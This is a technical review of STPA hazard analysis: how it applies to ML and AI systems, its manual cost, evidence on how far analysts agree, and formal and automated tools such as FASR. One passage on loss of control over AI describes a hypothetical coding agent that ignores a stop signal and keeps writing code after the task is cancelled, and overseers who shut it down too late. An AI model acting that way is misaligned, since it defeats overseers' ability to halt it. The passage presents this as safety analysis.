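Qi and colleagues rate their own method, DeepSTPA, as comprehensive at identifying hazards and ordinary STPA as only partial, though they also rate DeepSTPA's cost as higher. They compare it with an earlier published analysis whose control structure covered only the system in operation, and they acknowledge that a larger diagram will produce more UCAs. They also claim that the original STPA cannot identify the developers' UCAs, which is true only if the diagram leaves the developers out. STPA has always allowed managers and regulators as controllers, so an analyst can add developers without a new method.

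In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Diemert and Weber (2023) applied similar reasoning to systems that reconfigure themselves while running. They treat the part that makes the changes as a controller, which could, for example, retune a vehicle's brakes and leave them too weak for the conditions. They distinguish changes that engineers can show to be safe in advance from changes that the system has to assess while it runs. A detector that kept learning on the road would probably need assessment while it runs. If engineers release each new version themselves, they can test it first, but they may also need to repeat part of the hazard analysis.

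Hong and colleagues extend STPA to everyday products and, beyond physical danger, to harms such as poor recommendations. They also use it to invent controllers that a product lacks. They had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, draft much of the analysis of the trail assistant. The analysis listed 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. With the model's help, they merged the hazards into 50. Drafting the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

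They then examined what could go wrong when data scientists change the model or its prompts. One UCA is upgrading the model without thorough analysis, and another is acting too late. In a loss scenario for the first, the data scientists trust the new version's improvements and don't check how it works with the API. The analysis also showed that their first design had a monitoring dashboard but no procedure to ensure that an operator checked it.

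The missing procedure is a useful finding for an app that looks harmless. The UCAs are vague because "premature" and "delayed" don't specify the context. "The data scientists upgrade the model before checking that it still requests trail information correctly" would be testable. Some of the 50 hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing safeguards rather than dangerous states. Hong and colleagues admit that the analysis quickly became unmanageable without technical support, and warn developers not to let a language model replace their judgement. They didn't compare the draft with an expert's analysis, so the large number of hazards isn't evidence that it was complete.

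Two recent papers apply STPA to the loss of human control over advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an intelligence agency whose AI agent flags chat messages about planned bombings. The hazard is a bombing threat that nobody identifies. The controllers are the people who oversee the agent, and the paper lists one UCA of each type for them. Two of these are updating the agent unnecessarily, which may cause errors elsewhere, and taking an inadequate agent out of operation too late.

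In the example for wrong duration, the human controller takes the agent out of operation, then believes it is safe and puts it back into use. The belief is a cause, so it belongs in a loss scenario. A better UCA would be "The controller puts the agent back into use before anyone has corrected the fault."

Barrett and colleagues expect wrong timing and wrong duration to be particularly difficult to deal with, because an AI system may act much faster than the people controlling it. Carlucci and colleagues identify a UCA of this kind, in which the safety team shuts down the coding agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. In one of their loss scenarios, the team correctly sees that it must act, but the company's approval process takes too long. No component has failed, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

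Barrett and colleagues treat the agent only as part of the controlled process, so its failure to flag a conversation appears among the loss scenarios and not in the list of UCAs. Carlucci and colleagues also treat the agent as a controller and give it UCAs of its own. Treating it as a controller seems better for any agent that can change things directly, because the analyst then has to consider each of its actions under all four UCA types. Both papers analyse hypothetical organisations, so they show that analysts can write such UCAs but not how often the events they describe occur.

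### Where the inside of the model belongs

In all the studies Qi and colleagues surveyed, the smallest unit in the control structure was a whole component, so the model was treated as a closed box. They object that a model's failure may begin in one of its layers. DeepSTPA therefore includes UCAs for the layers. In one, a convolutional layer, which extracts features from an image, uses too large a window or moves it across the image in steps that are too big, and so extracts too little information.

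This is a cause, not a UCA. The layer passes features to the next layer and gives no command that could be unsafe in one context and safe in another. Qi and colleagues use the problem to explain a UCA that ordinary STPA had already identified, in which the braking component does not provide the correct action signal. Fixing the window size would not remove that UCA from the table, because the model could fail to brake for many other reasons.

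Loss scenarios can include such explanations. In one scenario from the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, a controller's learned policy puts completing the task ahead of obeying a stop signal. They link this scenario to the UCA in which the agent writes code after the engineer has cancelled the task. The scenario concerns what the model has learned, but the UCA would be just as valid for an agent with hand-written rules. They report that STPA's standard procedure needed no modification.

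The objection has more force against STPA's fourth step, which prompts the analyst to ask why the model failed to brake but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to answer. Qi and colleagues say that a fuller list of causes for their example would require experts in reinforcement learning. One cause they do give, that the model generalises poorly, is close to restating that it fails in new situations. An engineer who traces a fault in ordinary code can often correct the faulty line, but a team working with a learned model may only be able to add training data, test again and keep a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model.

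Knowledge of the model can also help with the third step. If tests show that the detector relies heavily on leg movement, the team should check what the car does around wheelchair users and people in long coats. Usually the UCA will still be "does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path", and the team will add a loss scenario and a test. Occasionally the team will also notice a context that the table lacks.

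## What the manual step costs and how far analysts agree

People who want to automate the search for UCAs usually argue that the manual work is slow and that different analysts produce different tables. Few researchers have tested either claim.

### Cells, UCAs and hours

A modest system might have 12 controllers that can each give five commands. With four UCA types, its table has 12 × 5 × 4 = 240 cells. The number of UCAs in those cells is harder to predict. The full table for the aircraft's wheel brakes has 37 UCAs in 24 cells, and the same ratio would give 370 UCAs here. Carlucci and colleagues' table for a coding agent has 22 UCAs in 28 cells, a ratio that would give about 190.

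If each cell took ten minutes, which is a guess, a team of five would need 40 hours of meetings, or 200 person-hours. A cell that doesn't apply takes seconds, while the autobrake's "provided" cell could take an hour. The estimate leaves out time spent on the control structure and the loss scenarios, and it would rise steeply if the team checked every combination of conditions.

Few publications report the hours spent, and even UCA counts can be hard to interpret. *Experience with the use of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Identification* (Hansen, 2018) describes a workshop on new software for securing work areas on Norway's railways. The team analysed just one of the software's functions and identified 45 UCAs. It then removed those that an existing or planned safeguard addressed, which left eight.

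Those eight are a poor measure of the work, because STPA still counts a UCA when a safeguard already exists. The team dropped "does not call", for example, because the software blocks the next steps until the call takes place. The count of 45 is also imperfect, since one entry, a lost data connection during the call, is a cause rather than a UCA. Still, 45 entries for one function suggest that a whole system could easily produce hundreds. Hansen also notes that published STPA analyses are often extensive and demanding, and that few examples show how to fit one into a workshop.

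The best figures on time come from a classroom study, *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), which divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group applied STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) once, using a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours to derive safety requirements for the software.

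| Mean of three group reports | STPA | FMEA | Fault trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |
| Share of all requirements reported | 0.443 | 0.326 | 0.231 |
| Share of requirement types covered | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

STPA took longer than the other two methods, and the differences were statistically significant. This counts against the claim in the *STPA Handbook* that STPA needs fewer resources than older methods, at least for beginners. But the STPA groups wrote down more requirements. On these averages, they recorded about 10% more per minute than the FMEA groups and 45% more than the fault-tree groups. They also came close to the two-hour limit, so they might have found more with more time.

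Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated the second row, which they call "recall", by dividing the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. They didn't compare the students' requirements with an expert's list. The three means add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods produced the same requirement, or the total counts duplicates separately. The figure therefore measures how many requirements the students wrote, regardless of whether they were right. A group that split one requirement into three would have scored higher. This problem affects the share of requirement types less, and STPA's lead over FMEA on that measure is small.

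Seven students working for 116 minutes spent about 13.5 working hours in total on one simplified system, which covered the whole analysis and not only the UCAs. Professionals might be faster on a system they know, but a real system is also much larger. Training takes additional time. Thomas estimates about 40 hours to become proficient, and Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, refer to an 80-hour class.

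The claim that the work is slow is therefore plausible for large systems, but the time it takes has been poorly measured. None of these studies reports the hours a professional team spent on UCAs alone, which a company would need to estimate how much time a tool could save.

### Repeating the work after a model update

Suppose a carmaker releases a new version of its pedestrian detector every month, and its braking system has a table with 240 cells. Rechecking each cell for two minutes would take eight hours per release, or almost 100 hours a year. Redoing the whole table for each release, at ten minutes per cell, would take 480 hours a year. These figures are invented, but any analysis that takes weeks will fall behind a model that changes every month.

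Much of the table should stay valid after an update, because the UCAs don't depend on which detector the car uses. Analysts need to return to the third step when an update changes what the system can do or where or when people use it. If engineers give a coding agent access to a payment service, each new command adds four cells. If they approve the car for driving at night, every existing cell may need new contexts. An update can also invalidate an assumption that justified leaving a cell empty.

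After a model is retrained, it is hard to know which cells of the table to recheck. When engineers change ordinary software, they can compare the two versions of the code and often confine the new analysis to the functions that changed. Retraining can change most of a model's weights at once, and comparing the weights doesn't show which behaviour changed. Tests can show only some of the differences. A cautious team therefore has to recheck the whole table, a step that teams will be tempted to skip when they are short of time.

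A team that repeats the analysis after an update also needs the method to give consistent results. If the new table has five more UCAs than last month's, the update may have introduced them, or the analysts may have thought of more this time.

### Does an analyst repeat the result, and does it match an expert's?

"Analysts differ" can mean that one analyst gets different results on different days, that two analysts disagree, or that an analyst's result differs from an expert's. One of these can happen without the others. For example, an analyst who always misses the same UCA gets consistent but incomplete results, and two novices can agree on a table that an expert would reject.

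Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. Like STPA, the other two methods look for risks across a whole system of people and technology. The researchers measured how repeatable the results were and how well they matched a reference analysis. Participants applied the methods twice so that each person's two sets of results could be compared.

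The researchers scored the results using signal detection theory, which describes how well people and instruments pick out a signal from noise. A risk in both the participant's analysis and the reference is a hit. A risk only in the reference is a miss, and a risk only in the participant's analysis is a false alarm. A possible entry that both leave out is a correct rejection. The same scheme can measure repeatability if the participant's other analysis replaces the reference.

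STPA yielded the longest list of risks of the three methods, but its repeatability and its agreement with the reference were only weak to moderate. The differences between the methods weren't statistically significant, so STPA's longer list didn't make it measurably more accurate. The result also gives no reason to switch to either of the other methods, whose repeatability and accuracy were similarly limited. Hulme and colleagues still see merit in using all three, but want changes that would make them more reliable.

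The study didn't test whether participants agreed with one another, but some disagreement seems unavoidable if people don't reproduce even their own results. The study also tested individuals, whereas the Handbook recommends that teams carry out STPA.

### Do different analysts agree?

No published study appears to have measured whether analysts working separately on the same system identify the same UCAs. The students' experiment couldn't measure this, because no two groups applied STPA to the same system. The closest evidence is about CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which is also based on STAMP. Investigators use CAST after an accident to work out which controls failed and why.

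*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compares CAST with two other accident-analysis methods, AcciMap and AcciNet. Thirty safety and human-factors practitioners practised each method on a ferry disaster, then worked alone for an hour under exam conditions to analyse a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Uber test car killed a pedestrian. They repeated the whole exercise four weeks later.

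For CAST, the researchers gave each participant a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback mechanisms, along with a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. Participants matched each factor to a mechanism and then classified the factor by type of control or feedback failure.

The researchers made 360 comparisons across the three methods. Ninety compared a participant's first analysis with the same person's second one. The other 270 compared analyses by different people, but included only ten of the thirty participants, chosen for their experience and range of backgrounds. Ninety of those 270 were for CAST, and they consist of 45 pairs of people, each counted in both directions.

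The main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections into one number. It is 1 when two analyses are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers treat 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

| Comparison | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart (mean) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
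| Different people (median) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

Participants agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST than when they used the other methods. The researchers suggest that CAST's control structure and simple list of failure types may explain this. But CAST's hit rate between participants was 0.57, below the 0.80 that the researchers considered acceptable. False alarms were rare for all three methods, mainly because each factor could be put in many wrong places and a participant could choose only a few of them.

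Participants were better at matching factors to mechanisms than at classifying the failures, with mean hit rates of 0.66 and 0.43 respectively when they repeated the exercise. STPA could well have a similar problem, since the four UCA types overlap. Two analysts could find the same danger in a late brake command but record it under different UCA types.

The CAST study is only indirect evidence about UCAs. Its participants knew what had happened and had a list of the factors. The researchers expect that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures. Agreement on UCAs could be lower still, because analysts also have to imagine dangerous contexts and think of the entries themselves. However, only two of the thirty participants rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training, and experienced analysts might agree more.

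An earlier study by Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019), which *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises, compared independent analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea and found more agreement. The causal factors that different analysts identified overlapped by 65% with CAST and 38% with AcciMap. Percentage overlap is a different measure from the Matthews coefficient, so the 65% and the 0.49 can't be compared directly.

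Anyone who measures agreement on UCAs must also decide when two entries count as the same. Hansen faced this problem when comparing the railway workshop with earlier workshops that used other methods. Four hazards from one of them corresponded to nine UCAs, and eight failure modes from another corresponded to 14. STPA analysts can also differ in how finely they divide their entries. If one writes "does not brake when a pedestrian is in the path" and another writes separate entries for adults, children and wheelchair users, a strict comparison would show almost no agreement.

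Evidence is also scarce for other systems methods in human factors and ergonomics. In *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, Salmon and colleagues (2020) list a lack of evidence on reliability and validity among these methods' long-standing problems.

### Teams and pooled results

The most encouraging evidence comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which investigated whether its staff could learn to review STPA analyses submitted by nuclear companies. John Thomas, who co-wrote the Handbook, led the investigation with three NRC staff. Fifty-nine people attended some of its seminars, workshops and discussions. They included electrical engineers, inspectors and specialists in cybersecurity and risk assessment.

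In the workshops, Thomas and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups of two to eight. Each group applied STPA to two real nuclear systems, both with flaws that the original design teams had overlooked. The groups didn't know this until they had submitted their results. All the groups found real flaws. The report concludes that a small team with varied backgrounds "can achieve consistent results", and that teams of about four or more were the most consistent.

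Thomas and colleagues base that conclusion on observation. They give no agreement score and don't say how they judged consistency. Two groups could both find the known flaw and still differ on most of their UCAs. An expert facilitator was available to answer questions about the method, which may have made the groups more alike. Thomas also has a professional interest in the method, as he did in the earlier trial with aviation authorities. Because the groups were random and the flaws were concealed, the study is decent evidence that newly trained teams can find real problems. It is much weaker evidence that two teams would produce the same table.

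The NRC staff were more cautious in the part of the report they wrote themselves. They listed an analysis's dependence on the analysts' competence as a source of uncertainty, and said the agency had no criteria for judging that competence. This matters because a regulator has to decide whether to trust a table that someone else made.

A larger team could be more consistent because one analyst may catch a UCA that another misses. If each analyst has an even chance of thinking of a particular UCA, one working alone misses it half the time, but four working separately all miss it only one time in sixteen. If each has only a one-in-twenty chance, all four still miss it about four times in five. Adding people helps most with UCAs that are fairly easy to see. It helps less when everyone has the same training and therefore the same blind spots, which is a good reason to mix backgrounds.

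Dallat, Salmon and Goode found a similar effect with Net-HARMS in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. They compared participants' results with an expert reference analysis, which Dallat and Salmon had written and experts had reviewed. Individuals performed poorly, but validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled the results. Subject-matter experts then examined the false alarms and concluded that some may have been credible risks missing from the reference, so even a carefully prepared reference can be incomplete.

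Pooling doesn't always help, because combining unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits, according to *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. For UCAs, the balance depends on how much work a false alarm creates. A reviewer can delete a badly reasoned UCA in a few minutes, whereas a missing one may never be found. That favours pooling for a table of 24 cells. With 240 cells and five analysts, however, somebody has to merge well over a thousand entries, many of which describe the same danger in different words.

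### The case for automating and the case against

The case for automating to save analysts' time is strongest for the routine parts of the work. A program can list 240 cells without skipping any and present them all again after each model update. If it also suggests UCAs, the team could pool them with its own, as it would with an extra analyst's. This would be most useful to a small company that can't bring four specialists together for a week.

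But a tool saves time only if checking its suggestions takes less time than writing the UCAs by hand. If it proposes 400 UCAs and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the review takes more than 33 hours. That is not far below the 40 hours estimated for filling in the 240 cells by hand, though one reviewer costs less than a team of five. Reviewers who hurry will save more time but miss more mistakes.

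Consistency is a weaker argument for automation than it looks, because a program that follows fixed rules would also repeat any omission every time. If a company used one tool for all its products, the same omission could affect them all, whereas separate teams would probably miss different things. The program would still make it easier to see what a model update had changed, since it produces the same table from the same inputs.

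Some disagreement between analysts is also useful. A pilot may think of a tailwind, and a maintenance engineer may think of wheels still spinning as the landing gear retracts. A UCA is not wrong just because only one of them identified it. The credible false alarms in the Net-HARMS study and the improvement from pooling support this view.

The CAST results suggest that not all disagreement comes from differences in what people know. If people differed mainly for that reason, they should agree with their own earlier work more than with other people's. This happened with AcciMap and AcciNet. With CAST, people agreed with one another about as much as with their own earlier work, which looks more like inconsistency than expertise. The comparison is rough, because the ten people in it had more experience than many of the others, and everyone had received more training by the second session. The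 exercise also gave people little chance to use special knowledge, since everybody worked from the same list of factors.

Another objection to automation is that the discussion may be worth as much as the table. To decide whether the crew can safely switch off the brake control unit, engineers and pilots have to explain to each other what the unit does. In the NRC workshops, most of the confusion participants reported was about the systems they were analysing, not about STPA. Working through such confusion gives a team a better understanding of its system, which it may not get from a finished table. Supporters of automation can reply that routine cells take up much of a long workshop and that a tool would leave more time for the difficult ones, but neither side has measured what teams learn.

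A fairly simple experiment could settle part of the dispute. Several trained teams would analyse the same system separately, and an independent panel would judge every UCA that only one team had found, without knowing which team it came from. If most of these UCAs were valid, companies would benefit from paying for more teams or adding a tool that identifies UCAs differently from their analysts. If most were invalid or trivial, a more uniform procedure would miss few useful ones.

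## Deriving unsafe control actions from tables and formal models

A hand-made UCA table includes only the contexts its analysts thought of. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) proposed listing contexts systematically. Other researchers have since built tools that automate more of the work, from organizing the tables to deciding which commands are unsafe.

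### One command, two questions

Thomas describes a UCA by its controller, type, control action and context. The type is either "provided" or "not provided". Extra columns in the table cover commands that come too early or too late. Duration needs no column because a command to stop an action is treated as a separate command. When Leveson's group analysed stop commands, it found UCAs that its earlier analyses had missed, and in 2011 "applied too long" was added to STPA's list of ways a command can be unsafe.

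The context is a set of conditions, each pairing a variable with a value, such as "train motion: stopped". Writing the context this way makes vague entries easier to correct. For example, "the crew captures the H-II Transfer Vehicle too early" becomes "the crew captures it while its thrusters are on", which engineers can design against.

Analysts derive the variables from the hazards. For a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, one hazard is irradiating the wrong part of the patient. The first two variables are therefore the area the beam is about to hit and the areas it must avoid. The area about to be hit depends on the beam's aim and the patient's position, which depends partly on the position of the treatment table. Analysts can add these finer variables as the design develops.

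For each context there are two questions, which Thomas writes as predicates, or statements that are either true or false:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co): hazard H results if controller SC provides control action CA in context Co;
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co): hazard H results if controller SC does not provide control action CA in context Co.

Each context in which a predicate is true gives a UCA. A program can generate every combination from lists of controllers, commands, variables and values. Engineers then remove the combinations that aren't hazardous, which Thomas calls "a trimming exercise", but this takes the same knowledge of the system as writing UCAs by hand. Some newer tools divide the work in a similar way. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), ordinary code lists the cells and a language model fills them.

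### The brake command in sixteen contexts

The table below applies the procedure to the autobrake's brake command. The variables and answers are made up for illustration, but the hazards come from the Handbook. Flight phase has four values, the autobrake is either armed or not, and the aircraft's speed is either at or below V1 or above it. That gives 16 contexts (4 × 2 × 2) and, with two questions for each, 32 judgements. Contexts with the same answers share a row.

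| Flight phase | Autobrake | Speed | Contexts | Hazardous to brake? | Hazardous not to brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal takeoff | Either | Up to V1 | 2 | Yes (H-4.6) | No |
| Normal takeoff | Either | Above V1 | 2 | Yes (H-4.3) | No |
| Rejected takeoff | Armed | Up to V1 | 1 | No | Yes (H-4.1) |
| Rejected takeoff | Armed | Above V1 | 1 | Yes (H-4.3) | Yes (H-4.1) |
| Rejected takeoff | Not armed | Up to V1 | 1 | No | No |
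| Rejected takeoff | Not armed | Above V1 | 1 | Yes (H-4.3) | No |
| Landing roll | Armed | Either | 2 | No | Yes (H-4.1) |
| Landing roll | Not armed | Either | 2 | No | No |
| In the air | Either | Either | 4 | Yes (H-4.1) | No |

The answers assume that braking is the crew's job when the crew hasn't armed the autobrake, so the autobrake does no harm by not braking. They also assume that braking in the air is hazardous because the tyres could burst on landing, which would leave the aircraft less able to slow down.

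Merging the rows makes the table much easier to read. Thomas does the same for a train's doors, where four variables with two values each give 16 contexts, which merge into six rows. For example, keeping the doors closed isn't hazardous when the train is moving, whatever the other variables are.

A context table also records the safe cases, which a hand-made table usually omits. A reviewer can then challenge each "no", especially if the team writes down its reasons, as Thomas advises.

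The table includes a judgement for every context, yet it omits the UCA about wheels that are still spinning as the landing gear retracts. This is because the value "in the air" covers both the climb, when braking may be necessary, and the approach, when it is dangerous. Splitting this value in two would raise the total to 20 contexts and 40 judgements. Thomas warns of the same problem when analysts list a door as either open or closed, because it can also be partly open.

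### Contexts with no safe command

Thomas uses the two predicates to derive requirements. R(SC, CA, Co) is true when the controller must give the command in that context, and it has to satisfy two conditions for every hazard:

- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co): if giving the command is hazardous, the controller must not give it;
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co): if withholding the command is hazardous, the controller must give it.

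These conditions require braking in three contexts and forbid it in nine. In another three, neither choice is hazardous, so designers can decide based on other goals. Thomas adds a third predicate for such goals, which is true when the system needs the command to perform its function. A program can then detect contexts in which the system needs a command that the safety conditions forbid.

In the one remaining context, the crew has rejected the takeoff above V1 with the autobrake armed, and both predicates are true. Braking leads to deceleration after V1, and not braking leads to insufficient deceleration after a rejected takeoff, so no requirement can satisfy both conditions.

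A program can find this conflict by checking whether HP and HNP are ever true for the same command in the same context, but people usually have to resolve it. The engineers might decide that stopping is the lesser danger once the crew has rejected the takeoff. They might also conclude that the hazard about decelerating after V1 should apply only to takeoffs the crew means to continue. In that case the hazard was badly worded, and the autobrake needs no change. Thomas notes that a program could choose the less serious hazard if the team has ranked them, but he prefers a design change that avoids both.

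Thomas found more serious conflicts in a nuclear power plant. The main steam isolation valve is on the pipe that carries steam from a steam generator to the turbine. Closing it can contain a leak, but it also removes one way of cooling the reactor. The context table had four variables: whether a steam generator tube had ruptured, whether the feedwater pipe was leaking, whether the steam line was leaking, and whether other systems could provide enough cooling.

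Seven of the 16 contexts combined a rupture or leak with inadequate cooling from the other systems. In all seven, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses may not have considered these contexts for this valve. The group provisionally chose to leave the valve open in the one context where only a tube had ruptured and to close it in the other six. Existing controllers did not account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve after any rupture.

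Thomas leaves the final decision about the valve to specialists. The case is still good evidence for the method, because the conflicts were found with a table small enough to check by hand and involved combinations that experienced engineers may have overlooked.

### How the table grows, and ways to shrink it

Sixteen contexts are manageable, but the number multiplies with each new variable. Suppose a system has ten control actions whose safety depends on six variables, each with three values, such as low, normal and high for pressure. There are 3⁶ = 729 contexts, so the team has 729 × 10 × 2 = 14,580 judgements to make. At ten seconds each, that takes 40.5 hours. Thomas's columns for "too early" and "too late" double the count to 29,160, and a seventh three-valued variable would triple that.

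The simplest remedy is to use fewer values. If "normal" and "low" always lead to the same answers, the analysts can replace them with "not high". With two values for each of the six variables, the first total falls from 14,580 to 1,280. Broader variables also help. For example, Thomas uses a single variable for any emergency that requires people to leave the train, because the door controller must respond the same way to a fire as to a gas leak.

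Analysts can also write rules that each decide many rows of a table. For the reactor valve, one rule is that closing it can overheat the reactor if the other cooling systems are inadequate. A program can use this rule to mark the hazard in eight of the 16 contexts. In the brake table, one rule is that not braking is not hazardous when the autobrake is unarmed, which decides eight of the 32 judgements. The program then flags contexts that no rule covers or where rules conflict. Thomas reports using a few rules to complete tables with hundreds of rows.

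A single mistaken rule can also cause errors in several contexts. Suppose an analyst writes that braking during any takeoff is hazardous. The rule covers eight contexts and is wrong in two of them, where the crew has rejected the takeoff at or below V1. If another rule requires an armed autobrake to brake after a rejected takeoff, the program will flag a conflict. Without that second rule, every row still has an answer, so the table shows no sign of the error.

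Real controllers must infer facts such as "the train is moving" from sensor readings, so a table for software may need far more detail. In Thomas's method, engineers make the safety judgements in the broad table and separately describe how the sensor readings determine each variable. For the train, the readings come from three speed sensors, two platform sensors and several detectors for fire, smoke and gas. A program then substitutes the readings into the broad table and simplifies the result. Engineers don't have to judge the thousands of detailed rows, but any mistake in the broad table or the sensor descriptions also appears in the detailed table.

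The team can also save work by judging only a sample of contexts. Software testers often choose test cases so that every pair of values appears together at least once. With six three-valued variables, 12 well-chosen contexts can cover all 135 pairs. For ten control actions, the team would then make 240 judgements instead of 14,580.

This works if one or two conditions are enough to make a command hazardous. When a hazard depends on three conditions together, the sample can miss it. Twelve contexts leave out at least 300 of the 540 possible combinations of three values. In the brake table, eight contexts are enough to cover every pair, but they could easily leave out the conflict, which needs a rejected takeoff, an armed autobrake and a speed above V1. Rules are therefore safer than sampling, provided someone checks them.

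### From filing the answers to working them out

A-STPA, an early open-source tool, automates the record-keeping. Analysts use it to list losses and hazards, link them to safety constraints, draw the control structure, add a process model to the diagram, edit the UCA table and export the finished analysis. They still make every judgement, but they don't have to renumber hazards or search for broken links by hand.

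XSTAMPP, its successor, also generates combinations of process-model values and turns the hazardous ones into formal requirements. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) builds on Thomas's context tables in the same way and uses the results to produce software tests. The requirements are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. For the autobrake, one requirement would be:

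G((phase = landing roll ∧ autobrake = armed) → brake)

G means "at every moment", so the formula requires an armed autobrake to brake throughout the landing roll. This requirement is stricter than the UCA. A real autobrake takes a moment to respond and may briefly release the brakes to prevent a skid, so a correct design would fail the check unless engineers added these exceptions to the formula.

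Abdulkhaleq, who developed XSTAMPP, describes building a model of the software's safe behaviour from the control structure and the process model. NuSMV, a model checker, then searches the model's possible states for any that break a requirement. If it finds none, the model meets the requirements the team wrote. If the team missed a UCA and so never wrote a requirement for it, the check can't reveal the omission.

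*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) also starts from a context table for each control action. It adds UCA types for commands that come too early or too late, and for continuous commands that stop too soon or last too long. It uses the UCAs to derive a model of how the controller should behave, so engineers don't have to design that behaviour first and correct it later. The model still depends on the context tables. The paper names PASTA (Pragmatic Automated System-Theoretic Process Analysis) among the tools that support STPA.

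In all these approaches, a person decides which contexts are hazardous. In *FSTPA-I*, also published in 2013, Asare, Lach and Stankovic proposed a framework that identifies them automatically. The engineer supplies the system's variables and their possible values, the timing of each control action, and the safety constraints. The framework derives the system's expected behaviour, then analyses what happens if a command is withheld, delayed or interrupted.

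One example is a high-energy power source behind a door. The door is open or closed and the power is on or off, so there are four possible states. The constraint is that the power must be off unless the door is completely closed. A computer can't switch the power off at the exact moment the door opens, so the engineer sets a short time limit. The system breaks the constraint if the computer never sends the "off" command or sends it after the limit, so the framework can identify both cases as hazardous without input from an analyst.

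The framework also distinguishes commands that take effect at once from commands that take time. An operator may start to close the door and stop halfway. The door then still counts as open, so switching on the power is hazardous. An analyst who modeled the door as either open or closed might easily have missed this.

Asare and colleagues aimed to remove the ambiguity that arises when each engineer interprets the listed combinations for themselves. They applied the framework to many published STPA examples and report that it identified the same hazards as the earlier analyses. This result is encouraging, but they knew the published answers when they wrote the constraints. They also acknowledge that deciding on the constraints remains largely manual. A wrong constraint would produce precise but wrong answers.

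### FASR: unsafe control actions as deviations

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed FASR (Formalizing and Automating STPA with Robustness), a tool that derives UCAs from a model of the system. Engineers describe the critical parts of the system in SysML, a standard diagram language for systems engineering, using the commercial program Cameo. FASR translates the diagrams into TLA+, a mathematical language that describes a system as states and the steps between them. Another Carnegie Mellon tool, Fortis, then analyses the model's robustness. FASR classifies the results and shows the UCAs in Cameo in a standard format for hazard analyses.

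Robustness here means how far behaviour can depart from what is expected before the system breaks a safety property. FASR applies this idea to the controller's commands, where a departure that breaks the property is a UCA.

A simplified landing shows how this works, with invented numbers. An aircraft touches down with 1,800 metres of runway left and needs 1,200 metres of braking to reach taxi speed. The autobrake should start braking at touchdown, and the safety property is that the aircraft reaches taxi speed before the runway ends. The analysis compares various departures from this plan:

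| Departure from the expected commands | Result | UCA type |
|---|---|---|
| Braking starts 300 metres after touchdown | The aircraft slows in time | None |
| Braking starts 700 metres after touchdown | The aircraft runs off the runway | Wrong timing or order |
| Braking never starts | The aircraft runs off the runway | Not provided |
| Braking starts at touchdown but ends after 500 metres and doesn't resume | The aircraft runs off the runway | Wrong duration |

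If the model includes distances or times, this kind of analysis can also give a value for the limit that a constraint written by hand leaves as "X". In the example, braking must start within 600 metres of touchdown.

*FASR*, the 2026 paper on the tool, demonstrates it on an aircraft's Braking System Control Unit, the same kind of controller as in the Handbook's main example. The researchers also asked nine people with varied backgrounds in STPA, modelling and formal methods to try it. Most considered it useful for identifying UCAs, and they suggested improvements that would make it suitable for more kinds of systems and analysts.

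The researchers call the user study preliminary, and nine opinions can't show whether FASR saves time or finds UCAs that analysts miss. The braking example would suit a stricter test, because the Handbook's appendix lists 13 UCAs for the autobrake's brake command. Comparing FASR's output with that list would show which of the 13 it missed and whether it added any valid ones.

### Complete with respect to what?

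*FASR* claims "automated, complete identification" of UCAs. The project's web page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Formalization and Automation of STPA with Robustness (FASR)* (2025), describes the more modest aim of partly automating STPA. The two descriptions are compatible if "complete" refers to the search, because a program can examine every departure within a finite model but can't find dangers that depend on something outside the model.

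The runway example has several such gaps. The model includes only one braking distance, 1,200 metres, which might be right for a dry runway. The analysis therefore treats a delay of 500 metres as safe, although the aircraft could run off the end in heavy rain. The analysis also can't identify the UCA about spinning wheels, because the model doesn't include the landing gear.

The safety property also limits which unsafe control actions the analysis can find. It requires only that the aircraft reach taxi speed in time, so an autobrake that keeps braking until the aircraft stops on an active runway doesn't violate it. To catch this, the team would need a second property about clearing the runway for the next aircraft.

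The result also depends on which departures the analysis considers. If the model treats braking as either on or off, the program can test missing, extra, early and late commands, but not braking that is too weak or stronger on one side than the other. The Handbook lists both as UCAs.

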